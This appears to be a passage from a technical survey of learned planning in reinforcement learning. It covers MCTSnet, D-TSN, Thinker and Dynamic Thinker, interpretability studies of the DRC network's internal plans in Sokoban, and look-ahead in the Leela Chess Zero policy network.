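Guez and colleagues trained MCTSnet to pick a known good action a* in each position. The loss is −log p(a*), where p(a*) is the probability the readout network gives to that action. For any given tree, backpropagation can train the readout, backup and embedding networks on this loss. The simulation policy makes discrete choices, so it needs REINFORCE. In its plain form, REINFORCE uses the negative of the final loss as the training signal for every choice in every simulation.

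MCTSnet can do better because the readout network can give an answer after any simulation, not only the last. Let ℓ_m be the loss after simulation m, and let ℓ₀ be 0. The reward for simulation m is the amount by which it lowered the loss:

r_m = ℓ_{m−1} − ℓ_m

Over M simulations, these rewards add up to −ℓ_M, because all the intermediate losses cancel. Maximising their sum is therefore the same as minimising the final loss. Choices in simulation m can't affect rewards that came before it, so their credit needs to include only the rewards from that point on:

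R_m = r_m + r_{m+1} + … + r_M = ℓ_{m−1} − ℓ_M

Training raises the log-probability of the choices in simulation m in proportion to R_m. The loss before the simulation acts as a baseline, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy, especially for later simulations, while keeping it correct on average.

Guez and colleagues then added a discount γ, which multiplies the reward from the next simulation by γ, the reward after that by γ², and so on. Suppose the losses after three simulations are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4.

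| Simulation | Loss afterwards | Probability of the good action | Reward | Return with γ = 1 | Return with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.30 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Plain REINFORCE would give every choice a signal of −0.4, even though the second and third simulations both helped. The large negative reward for the first simulation does no harm, because that simulation only embeds the root and makes no choices.

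With γ = 1, the second simulation gets credit for the third one's improvement as well as its own. It may deserve that credit if it uncovered the state that the third simulation explored further, but the third may have succeeded for unrelated reasons. With γ = 0, each simulation gets credit only for its immediate effect. This removes noise but undervalues simulations that help only later, such as one that checks the first of two doors when only a path through both is worth taking. In the experiments, values below 1 worked better than 1, though the advantage shrank late in training.

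### What MCTSnet achieved in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues tested MCTSnet on the same kind of Sokoban levels as I2A. The table compares planners with 25 simulations per move.

| Planner | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| MCTSnet | 84% |
| MCTS with learned policy and value networks | About 65% |
| MCTS with a learned value network | About 30% |

MCTS with only a value network needed about 20 times as many simulations to match MCTSnet. MCTS with both a value network and a learned policy is the fairer comparison, because MCTSnet's simulation policy included a learned prior. MCTSnet still led that version by 19 percentage points.

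Guez and colleagues also tested MCTSnet with a sham model that always returned the current state and a reward of 0, a control like I2A's copy-model agent. This version solved fewer levels, so the original MCTSnet was using information from the states it simulated.

In this experiment, most of the benefit of learning to search came from learning how to combine the results, and less came from learning where to search. An MCTSnet that chose its simulated actions at random performed reasonably well, because it could still learn how to store and combine the results. A simulation policy trained with plain REINFORCE did better than random choices, and the new credit assignment method and stronger policy design improved it further. But a simulation policy that used only the prior, and so ignored what the search had found, came fairly close to the best version.

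MCTSnet also depended heavily on the kind of search it was meant to improve on. Its training labels came from running MCTS on 250,000 levels with about 2,000 simulations per step. Solved levels took about 60 steps and failed ones 100, so the labels required roughly 30 billion simulations. The MCTS search solved about 92% of the levels, and training a network only to copy its moves does not directly reward solving more. Guez and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as an extension but did not test it.

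The simulator was exact, so the experiment did not test how model errors affect MCTSnet. The searches were also small, with 25 simulations compared with the 800 that MuZero uses in board games. Networks trained with more simulations generally learned faster and performed better, but each network used the same number in training and testing. It therefore remained unclear whether a trained MCTSnet would keep improving if given more simulations, as MCTS does.

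### From MCTSnets to later searches

*Differentiable Tree Search Network* (Mittal and Lee, 2024) combined TreeQN's learned hidden-state model with MCTSnet's method of assigning credit. The network, D-TSN, expands one promising state at a time instead of the whole tree. It scores each unexpanded state by adding the predicted rewards along the path to the state's estimated value, then samples one, favouring high scores. After ten expansions, it carries values back to the root with an ordinary maximum instead of MCTSnet's learned aggregation.

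Sampling lets REINFORCE train the choice of which state to expand. As in MCTSnet, the credit for each expansion depends on how much the loss falls from that point on.

Mittal and Lee trained agents on 1,000 recorded routes in which a robot leaves a hall with two exits and heads for a target outside. They then closed one exit, which often forces the robot to take a longer way round.

| Agent | Success with two exits | Success with one exit |
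|---|---|---|
| Network without a model | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| TreeQN, depth two | 95.4% | 51.8% |
| Best-first search with a separately trained model | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| D-TSN | 99.0% | 99.3% |

The third agent used the same kind of search as D-TSN, but its model and value function were trained without the search. When the researchers raised the number of expansions from 10 to 50, that agent's success with one exit fell from 86.9% to 80.4%, while D-TSN's rose to 99.6%. In a longer search, errors in the separately trained model had more chances to lead the agent to a bad decision. D-TSN's model was trained inside the search, so errors that led to bad decisions raised the loss.

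Again, learning which states to expand made a small difference. D-TSN's success rate with one exit was 97.7% without that part of the training signal and 98.5% with a plain REINFORCE signal. D-TSN also beat TreeQN in 13 of 16 procedurally generated video games. TreeQN could not search deeper than two steps in these tests because the full tree exceeded the graphics card's memory of about 11 gigabytes. D-TSN works only with deterministic environments and a fixed set of actions.

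Hand-written selection rules are still common in tree search, and speed may be one reason. The 2026 agent in *Finding the Time to Think* runs 32 PUCT searches in parallel and evaluates all their new leaves in a single network call. The other nodes need only simple arithmetic. MCTSnet has to run its simulation policy and backup networks at every node along the path, and Guez and colleagues trained it with 32 parallel workers, each processing one position at a time.

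## Can ordinary reinforcement learning teach an agent to use a learned world model?

MCTSnet used an exact simulator and learned to search by copying the moves of a much larger tree search. Without those two aids, an agent has to learn its world model and how to search with it at the same time, from the rewards for its real actions. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) showed that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do this in Sokoban if each call to the world model is treated as an ordinary action.

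Thinker combines the environment and a world model into one larger decision problem, then trains an agent on it with an unmodified reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the agent's actions go to the model, and a few go to the real environment. Chung and colleagues used IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy (the actor) by policy gradient and uses a learned value function (the critic) as the baseline. Unlike the Imagination-based Planner's controller, the agent learns without derivatives from the world model, so it can choose among discrete moves.

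### One stage of twenty steps

The enlarged problem runs in stages of 19 imagined steps followed by one real step. At each imagined step, the agent picks an action to try in the model and decides whether to continue from the predicted state or return to the root, the real state where the stage began. Thinker returns the agent to the root once a rollout is five steps long, because a learned model may be inaccurate beyond that depth. At the twentieth step, the agent acts in the real environment, and a new stage starts from the resulting state.

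Chung and colleagues show one such stage from a trained agent playing Sokoban. As in MCTS, the predicted return combines the rewards along the rollout with the value of the state the rollout has reached.

| Rollout | Predicted return after each imagined step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.73, 6.36, 6.41, 6.05, 6.39 |
| 2 | 6.73, 6.36, 6.11, 6.41, 6.45 |
| 3 | 7.25, 7.09, 7.48, 7.43, 7.56 |
| 4 | 5.47, 5.46, 5.59, 6.01 |

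The agent followed the third rollout for its next five real moves. The first two rollouts begin with the same two returns, so they probably begin with the same two moves. If so, their first move had ten visits in this stage, and the third rollout's first move had five. A rule that picks the most-visited action, as in MCTS, would then have chosen the worse move.

Imagined steps earn no reward, so the agent's only reward is what the environment gives for the real step. The discount for each step is γ^(1/20), so a stage of 20 steps discounts later rewards by γ, as one move does in the original game. In Sokoban, γ is 0.97 and the discount per step is about 0.9985. The agent therefore maximises the same total as it would without the model. It can also imagine a risky push to see what happens, since only real pushes affect the reward.

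The agent gets at most one reward every 20 steps, but the critic re-estimates future reward after every step, so an imagined step that raises the estimate gets credit at once. Suppose the critic's estimate is simply the best return found so far. In the stage above, the first step of the third rollout raises it from 6.73 to 7.25, which gives that step a signal of about 0.51 after discounting. MCTSnet got a similar signal from the fall in its loss, but computing that signal required the right move. Chung and colleagues suggest that the critic's step-by-step signal is why real rewards are enough, though they did not test this.

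Their main runs did include an extra reward for imagined steps that raised the best predicted return. They reduced it steadily to zero during training, because otherwise the agent could have collected it by standing still and imagining good plans. In a run without the extra reward, the agent did about as well.

### What the agent sees of its search

The agent could look at all the images its model predicts, but 19 Sokoban images of 80 by 80 pixels contain 364,800 numbers. Thinker condenses the search into 79 numbers instead. It describes two states, the root and the one the agent has just imagined, with 27 numbers each:

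- the predicted reward and the estimated value (2 numbers)
- the action that led to the state (5, one for each possible action)
- the probability that a base policy gives to each action (5)
- the mean return found so far after each action (5)
- the maximum return found so far after each action (5)
- the number of visits to each action (5)

Another 20 numbers mark the position within the stage. The last five give the current rollout's return, the rewards it has collected, the best return so far, the discount at the current depth, and whether the agent has just gone back to the root. The agent also receives the world model's hidden state for the state it has just imagined. A recurrent network lets the agent remember earlier steps.

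The base policy is a network that learns to imitate the agent's real actions, so it approximates what the agent would do without searching. As in AlphaZero and MuZero, the agent and the base policy improve each other in a cycle, but here the search is learned.

### A world model in two parts

The world model consists of two recurrent networks. The first takes the real state and a sequence of actions, and predicts images, rewards and whether the episode has ended. The second takes the same inputs plus the predicted images, and outputs value estimates and the base policy. If a predicted image shows a nearly solved puzzle, the second network can use it to estimate a high value. If the images are wrong, the network can learn to rely on the real state and the actions instead.

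Comparing predicted and real images pixel by pixel would treat every pixel as equally important. In Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, a model trained this way drew good images with the ball missing. Thinker's model therefore minimises a feature loss,

‖ g(predicted image) − g(real image) ‖²

where g is the part of the second network that encodes images. This encoder learns to pick out what matters for values and actions, so a missing ball produces a large error. Training the first network leaves g unchanged. Otherwise, g could bring the error to zero by encoding every image as the same numbers.

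In Sokoban, training with the feature loss worked only slightly better than comparing pixels. The rest of the design mattered more. Performance fell sharply when Chung and colleagues merged the two networks or stopped training the model to predict images. With both changes, the model is equivalent to MuZero's.

### Results in Sokoban and Atari

The table shows the share of Sokoban levels each agent solved during training. DRC is a recurrent network with no explicit world model.

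| Agent | After 20 million frames | After 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 88% | 95% |
| DRC, original results | 80% | 93% |
| DRC, rerun by Chung and colleagues | 68% | 92% |
| IMPALA with a deep residual network | 14% | 45% |
| I2A | 21% | 43% |
| DreamerV3 | 12% | 32% |
| MuZero | 0% | 21% |
| VIN | 12% | 21% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 3% |

The closest control, the same actor-critic algorithm with a similar network but without Thinker, solved 56.7% of levels after 50 million frames. The other comparisons reflect speed of learning more than final ability, because researchers usually train these agents on at least 500 million frames. I2A, for instance, did far better in its original experiments, which were much longer.

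MuZero differs from Thinker in both its world model and its search. MuZero's figure comes from the experiments in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) later gave MuZero Thinker's two-part model in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. MuZero did better than in the original comparison, but Thinker still did best. Some of Thinker's lead over MuZero therefore came from its model rather than from learning to search.

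Across 57 Atari games, the median score after 200 million frames was 261% of human level with Thinker and 102% without it. The base policy alone reached 160%, so the trained agent gained a good deal from planning before it acted. But MuZero Reanalyze, which uses a fixed search, reached 731% with the same number of frames. Chung and colleagues had not tuned Thinker for Atari, and its scores were still rising steeply when training ended.

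The gains also varied widely between games.

| Game | Without Thinker | Thinker's base policy | Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopper Command | 1,046 | 43,691 | 843,973 |
| Seaquest | 1,501 | 32,993 | 432,855 |
| Breakout | 594 | 661 | 840 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 7,118 | 2,685 | 4,206 |
| Alien | 13,869 | 229 | 230 |

Each action in these games lasts four frames, so a five-step rollout covers about a third of a second of play. In a shooting game, that is long enough to see where a fast projectile will go. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player moves slowly, little changes in that time. Planning over longer actions might help, but Thinker can plan only with the game's basic actions. It also has no way to encourage exploration, and it scored almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very hard to find.

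### Which parts does the agent need?

Chung and colleagues removed or changed parts of the design and retrained the agent in Sokoban.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| 10 steps per stage instead of 20 | No loss |
| Depth limit of 10 instead of 5 | Slower at first, about the same in the end |
| No return statistics or visit counts | Slower learning, slightly worse in the end |
| No memory | No notable loss |
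| No statistics and no memory | Fails to learn to plan |
| No base policy or value estimates | Fails to learn |
| Random imagined actions | Much worse |

An agent with memory learned to plan without being given the mean return and visit count for each action, so it must have worked out its own way of summarising the rollouts. This bears on the objection that people supplied much of Thinker's search. Both statistics come from MCTS, where the mean return is called Q, and an agent that receives them has little left to learn about combining results. The value estimates were harder to replace. Without them, an agent can judge a rollout only by the rewards within it, and five moves of Sokoban often contain none.

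Random imagined actions affected Thinker differently from MCTSnet, which still performed reasonably well when it searched at random. Thinker's agent tends to carry out the plans it has imagined, and a random rollout seldom contains a plan worth following.

With a single step per stage, the agent never uses the model to look ahead but still sees the root's value estimate and base policy. Unexpectedly, it did worse than the same algorithm without Thinker. Randomly hiding the search summary a fifth of the time closed this gap. Chung and colleagues suspect that the critic had relied on the supplied value and made too little use of the puzzle itself. With two steps per stage, the agent already did better than the algorithm without Thinker.

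### How the learned search differs from MCTS

The trained Thinker agent's search was deep and narrow. MCTS returns to the root after one new state, but the agent usually continued for several. It went back when it reached the depth limit or when the rollout went badly, for example after it imagined pushing a box into a spot where it would be stuck. When Chung and colleagues raised the depth limit to 10, the agent searched much deeper, but its success rate barely changed.

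The agent also chose its real moves differently from MCTS. It most often chose the move with the highest maximum return, but visit counts mattered too. When the researchers applied MCTS's usual rule to the same searches, that rule picked the most-visited move more than 80% of the time, and only about half of those moves had the highest return.

The Thinker paper compared efficiency by running MCTS with the trained agent's own world model. MCTS needed 1,280 simulations per move to match the agent's performance with stages of 20 steps. However, the model had learned its values and base policy from Thinker's play, and the agent could read the model's hidden state as well as the results of its own search. The comparison also left out Gumbel MuZero, whose fixed search works well with few simulations.

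A smaller experiment measures the learned search more cleanly. Chung and colleagues used the exact rules of Sokoban and a frozen base policy that was only slightly better than random. The agent saw only the search summary, so it could not choose moves by looking at the puzzle. The table shows which exhaustive search, covering every sequence of moves to a given depth, came closest to the learned search.

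| Steps per stage | Comparable exhaustive search | Simulated moves in that search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Depth 3 | 155 |
| 20 | Slightly better than the agent at depth 4 | 780 |
| 40 | Worse than the agent at depth 5 | 3,905 |

With 10 steps, the agent also performed about as well as MCTS with 60 simulations. This is roughly a sixfold reduction, compared with 64-fold in the first test, though the two tests used different budgets and base policies. Reinforcement learning taught the agent to search efficiently, but even the best of these agents solved fewer than 30% of levels. The 95% solve rate in the main experiment therefore depended on improving the base policy along with the search.

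### The computing time behind each frame

Comparing agents by frames favours Thinker, because its 19 imagined steps per move don't count as frames. Counting those steps, Thinker makes a billion decisions over 50 million frames. On a machine with two A100 graphics processors, training took about seven days with Thinker, two with DRC and one with the plain actor-critic algorithm. DRC therefore reached 92% in less than a third of Thinker's time, and the plain algorithm could have trained on about seven times as many frames in a week.

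Thinker's training time compares better with that of other agents that use a world model. On the same machine, DreamerV3 took about eight days and MuZero, with 100 simulations per move, took ten. Thinker took only three days without its recurrent memory, which the ablations showed the agent does not need when it receives the search statistics.

### Learning when to stop

Thinker's agent takes 19 imagined steps even when the right move is obvious. Kevin Wang's *Dynamic Thinker* (2025) lets the agent choose when to stop by adding a "finish search" action and a fixed penalty for every step. The Imagination-based Planner had a similar choice and penalty.

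Wang tested the agent on knapsack problems, in which it picks from nine items with different weights and values without exceeding a weight limit. Two of the three versions gave a bonus for finding the best possible selection. For each version and penalty, Wang compared the agent with the best of six Thinker agents that searched for a fixed number of steps.

| Task | Penalty per step | Dynamic score | Best fixed score | Steps per move, dynamic | Steps per move, fixed |
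|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.0005 | 0.960 | 0.948 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.002 | 1.899 | 1.839 | 6.9 | 13 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | 1.600 | 3.8 | 9 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0 | 2.672 | 2.767 | 19.8 | 19 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0.0015 | 2.768 | 2.669 | 8.7 | 13 |

The dynamic agent had the higher score after penalties in 18 of 23 settings. It scored lower when the penalty was very high and, in the task with the larger bonus, also when the penalty was very low or zero. With no penalty, it could have matched the fixed agent by always searching for 19 steps, so its lower score suggests that training failed. In that task, moderate penalties led to better selections, as measured before the penalties were subtracted.

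The agent also learned to time its planning differently depending on the task. Without a bonus, it typically made its first choice without searching and searched more as the knapsack filled up. With the larger bonus, where one wrong item at the start could rule out the best selection, it often used the full 20 steps on its first choice and fewer later. However, nine items have only 512 possible combinations, and the agent had an exact simulator, so the results don't show whether it could learn when to stop searching in Sokoban with a learned model.

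### When one prediction is not enough

Thinker's model predicts a single next state for each action, so it can't represent random outcomes. Chung, Niekum and Krueger made Sokoban unpredictable by cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves at random. The worker then gradually faded from the model's predicted images, because the model couldn't predict where the worker would be. In a second test, they displayed the worker up to one square from its true position. The worker vanished completely from the model's predictions, and every agent performed poorly, including those that don't use a model.

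The experiments mainly tested how well an observer could predict an agent's next five moves. In ordinary Sokoban, a separate network that saw only MuZero's current state and move predicted all five correctly 40% of the time. This rose to 87% when the network also saw MuZero's most-visited rollout, and Thinker's rollouts brought a similar gain. The internal activity of DRC and a plain actor-critic agent helped much less. But an observer with an accurate world model could predict those two agents even better by running their policies forward in the model. When the model was poor, these predictions generally lost more accuracy than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. An agent's imagined plan can therefore help an observer predict its actions even when the plan is inaccurate about what will happen.

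## Can a network with no explicit world model learn to plan?

DRC, the recurrent network that came close to Thinker in Sokoban, does not call a world model or build a search tree. It is model-free, meaning it learns a policy and a value function from rewards without learning to predict the next state. But in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues argued that it plans. They expected a large, flexible network to learn its own planning procedure without a design that copies a search algorithm. Their evidence came from the agent's behaviour. Later researchers looked for evidence of planning in the network's memory and weights.

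### A memory shaped like the board

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square. It updates this memory with convolutions, so the new numbers at a square depend on that square and its immediate neighbours. DRC stacks several such layers and runs the whole stack for several rounds, called ticks, before each move. The usual version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three ticks.

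1. A small convolutional network encodes the image of the board.
2. The first layer updates its memory from the encoded image, its own previous memory and the latest output of the top layer. The second and third layers do the same, but with the output of the layer below.
3. The stack repeats this twice more with the same weights, for nine layer updates in all.
4. The final layers turn the top layer's output into action probabilities and a value estimate.

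The memory carries over to the next move, so a computation can continue while the agent acts. Each layer update passes information only to adjacent squares, apart from a shortcut that gives every square a summary of the whole grid. Guez and colleagues trained DRC with IMPALA, the actor-critic algorithm that Thinker also uses.

### Judging planning by behaviour

Many definitions of planning require an explicit model and explicit look-ahead. Guez and colleagues focused instead on behavior. In their view, an agent that plans should cope with a vast number of unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively few examples, and do better when it has more time to think.

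They first compared DRC with other designs in Sokoban. The table shows the share of unseen levels each agent solved after a billion steps of training, and how many trainable weights it has.

| Agent | Levels solved | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 99% | 2.0 million |
| ResNet (a very deep convolutional network) | 96% | 52.6 million |
| Plain convolutional network | 92% | 2.1 million |
| I2A, rerun with 15-step rollouts | 84% | 7.8 million |
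| Recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory | 74% | 2.2 million |
| ATreeC | 57% | 3.3 million |
| Value iteration network (VIN) | 56% | 0.06 million |

All three agents with a built-in planning structure did worse than the plain convolutional network. An agent clearly doesn't need such a structure to do well in Sokoban, but the table is weaker evidence that these structures are useless. Guez and colleagues give I2A's original result as 90% and point to two differences in their rerun. The original agent trained on newly generated levels throughout, while theirs trained on a fixed set and could overfit to it. The original world model was also trained in advance, while theirs was trained alongside the agent.

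The VIN was tiny, and its map-based design does not suit Sokoban. In a navigation task that suits this design, on a 32 by 32 grid, the VIN solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for DRC and 3% for a convolutional network. After ten million steps, DRC solved 99% and the VIN 97%.

DRC has a helpful structure of its own, a grid-shaped memory that lines up with the board. This suits a game in which each push affects only nearby squares. The recurrent network in the table that lacks this memory had about as many weights and the same three layers and three ticks, but it solved only 74% of levels. Repeating the same layers mattered less. A version with nine different layers and one tick learned more slowly at first, but solved 94% of a harder set of levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

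DRC did well on all three behavioural tests. After training on levels with four boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 percentage points when tested on levels with seven. I2A had lost 34 points in its own version of this test, and a DRC with one layer and one tick lost 18.5. When Guez and colleagues cut the training set from 900,000 levels to 10,000, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on its training levels. The gap for the smaller DRC was 33.5 points, although larger networks are often expected to memorise more.

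Researchers tested the effect of extra thinking time by holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept processing the same image. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory did not improve with the extra time.

These results don't settle whether DRC plans. Its memory is empty at the start of a level, so a few extra steps might help it recognise the position better without looking ahead. A large enough collection of heuristics might also cope with extra boxes. Guez and colleagues defend the behavioural approach with a thought experiment about a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude this network because of how it works inside.

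*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, sets a stricter standard, under which an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. The agent doesn't need a separate world model, but it must make these predictions internally, and they must influence what it does.

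### Walking in circles to gain time

The thinking-time test imposed extra computation on DRC. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, observed that the agent also delays on its own. It sometimes walks in a small circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box. Each step loses 0.1 points, but finishing a level earns 10, so a four-step detour is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about four percentage points.

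Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can do the most damage. When the researchers first held the agent still for six steps, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also held the agent still for the same number of steps just as it was about to start a circle. In at least 60% of levels, it then spent at least 30 steps following the path it would have taken after the circle.

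Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents stood still more often, but the total time they spent circling or standing still stayed about the same. The earlier agents had apparently walked in circles only because they had no other way to wait. The Imagination-based Planner and Dynamic Thinker had an explicit choice between thinking and acting, while DRC learned to make that choice using ordinary moves.

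The extra thinking time seems to prevent greedy play. In levels that DRC solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a storage square about four steps too early when it played without them.

### Reading the plan from the network's memory

If DRC uses this time to plan, its memory should contain the plan. Bush and colleagues looked for it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen.

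Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square and had just 160 weights, too few to work out a solution. The probes predicted the future far better than similar probes that received the board directly. Giving them access to the surrounding squares barely improved their predictions, so the network stores each part of its plan at the square where the move will happen.

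Together, the predictions form a route on the board. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from storage squares, often several at once. In some levels, the network first formed a direct but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. This is their main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, though it comes from inspecting examples. When they held the agent still for five steps, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. The agent began to benefit from thinking time at about the same point in training that its plans became decodable.

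A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They changed the agent's memory to mark the short route as "never" and to point the agent, or the box, towards the long one. Edits to the top layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of trials and push a box along it in 80.6%. Edits of similar size in random directions did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

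Taufeeque and colleagues tried a similar edit on difficult standard levels, changing only the next step. Edits with the box probe redirected a push in 82.5% of cases, where a case counted as a success if any alternative direction worked without leaving the box stuck. Edits with the agent probe succeeded in only 20.7%. When the editing stopped, the network usually returned to a better plan. The contrast with the high success rate on handcrafted levels suggests that the agent's plan consists mainly of box pushes and its own route follows from them.

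They also distinguished having a plan from searching, which means generating several plans, predicting the value of each and picking the best. They could not find a value for each plan in DRC's memory, and the levels on which DRC needed more thinking time were not the ones on which A* explored more states. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a single plan instead of searching among several.

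### How the network builds a plan

Probes can locate a plan but don't explain how the network constructs it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the construction to individual weights. The three layers of DRC(3,3) hold 96 channels, each with one number per square of the board. The researchers inspected every channel and found 59 "path channels" that store future movements. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

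The plan then develops through the network's convolution filters, called kernels.

1. Starting points. The encoder activates path channels next to the boxes, the storage squares and the agent.
2. Extension. Some kernels extend a path forwards from a box, and others extend one backwards from a storage square. Weaker kernels allow the path to turn, so it tends to run straight until something blocks it.
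3. Pruning. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the path channels. The extension kernels spread these back along the path, which erases its last stretch and lets another route grow from an earlier square.
4. Competition. If two directions are active at the same square, each weakens the other, and the stronger one soon wins.
5. Action. The agent's own channels copy the path of the box, shifted to the square from which the agent has to push. Further channels pick out the next move and pass it to the output.

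The competition is only among short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten moves. Separate long-term channels hold moves about 10 to 50 steps away. This separation matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push until the agent has made the first, and then the second push moves to a short-term channel.

In one 20 by 20 level, the network extended a path backwards from the storage square. The path turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative numbers then spread back from the second wall to the last junction, and the network switched to the other branch, which led to a solution. When the researchers made the numbers at the second wall positive, the network stopped pruning the path and planned a route straight through the wall.

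To test the path channels more broadly, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current image. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

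Editing the path channels directly also changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing through the earlier probes. The success rate was 86.3% for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels. The agent channels scored lower because they affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to repair one of its failures. DRC had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. After the researchers strengthened the kernels that maintain the memory, the network solved a 40 by 40 version of the level with the misleading branch. (The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports success at 1.2 and a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.) They also had to replace the network's final layers, which accept only one board size, with a small probe that reads the next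 move.

Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. In the main network, the competition between directions was present after 19 million of the two billion training steps.

The account is incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Small changes to an obstacle sometimes alter the plan for no apparent reason. They studied only DRC on Sokoban, although Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a ResNet and in MiniPacman.

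### Does DRC contain a world model?

The extension kernels contain some knowledge of how Sokoban works. They encode the square a box reaches after a push in each direction, and the negative numbers at walls rule out impossible pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these as components of a transition model, the part of a world model that predicts the next state. They also argue that parts of DRC correspond to all four things they say a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model, a rule for what to explore, and a way to value the results.

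Whether this amounts to a world model depends on the definition. DRC has none in the narrow sense of a component that can be queried for the next state and reward. Its path channels mark where boxes will go, but the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe does not predict the whole board after each push. DRC's transition model is also hard to separate from its search policy. The kernels that extend a path to the next square are stronger for straight lines than for turns, so the same weights encode both what a push does and which pushes to consider first. In MuZero, by contrast, the learned model and the selection formula are separate, and a programmer can replace one without changing the other.

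Under the broader definition of planning that Bush and colleagues use, an agent needs only to predict the consequences of its actions and choose accordingly. The wall experiment is good evidence that DRC does this. Changing what the network stored about an obstacle changed the route it planned, as changing the rules in an explicit model would. By this standard, DRC plans with partial knowledge of the game spread through its weights. But nobody can test that knowledge separately against the real game, or reuse it for a new task as I2A's designers reused one model for five versions of MiniPacman. It is also unclear how to count the network's imagined steps, since a single tick can extend many paths at once.

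How DRC evaluates plans is less like ordinary planning. Every step has a penalty, so a planner that maximised reward would choose the shorter of two otherwise equal routes. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two unfinished paths to the same storage square, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill. The network chose the longer one. It selects whichever path connects first with enough strength, which is usually the shortest only because paths grow a few squares at a time.

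The researchers regard DRC as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They think its goal differs slightly from the reward it was trained on. The 2024 study did not find a value for each plan, which weakens the case for the label, although competition between paths may partly serve the same purpose. If so, the network compares parts of plans square by square and does not need an overall score for each complete plan.

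### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have found a similar ability in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine uses MCTS, but its policy network can also choose a move without search, in a single pass through its 15 layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network on its own in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it treats the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats words.

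The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. If the network looks ahead, information about the follow-up should affect its choice of the first move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then copied the internal numbers for one square from the altered position into the network as it processed the original. Doing this at the square where the follow-up move would land cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, no other square had nearly as much influence.

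One part of the twelfth layer often carries information from the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the first move lands. Blocking this connection, one of about 1.5 million, greatly lowered the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other parts of the network track how particular pieces move, such as which squares a knight can reach. They seem to supply some knowledge of the rules, as the extension kernels do in DRC. A probe also predicted the landing square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

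Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles in which the network was split between two good moves. Disturbing the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the seventh was faint. Cruz could not rule out that the network relies on sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning.

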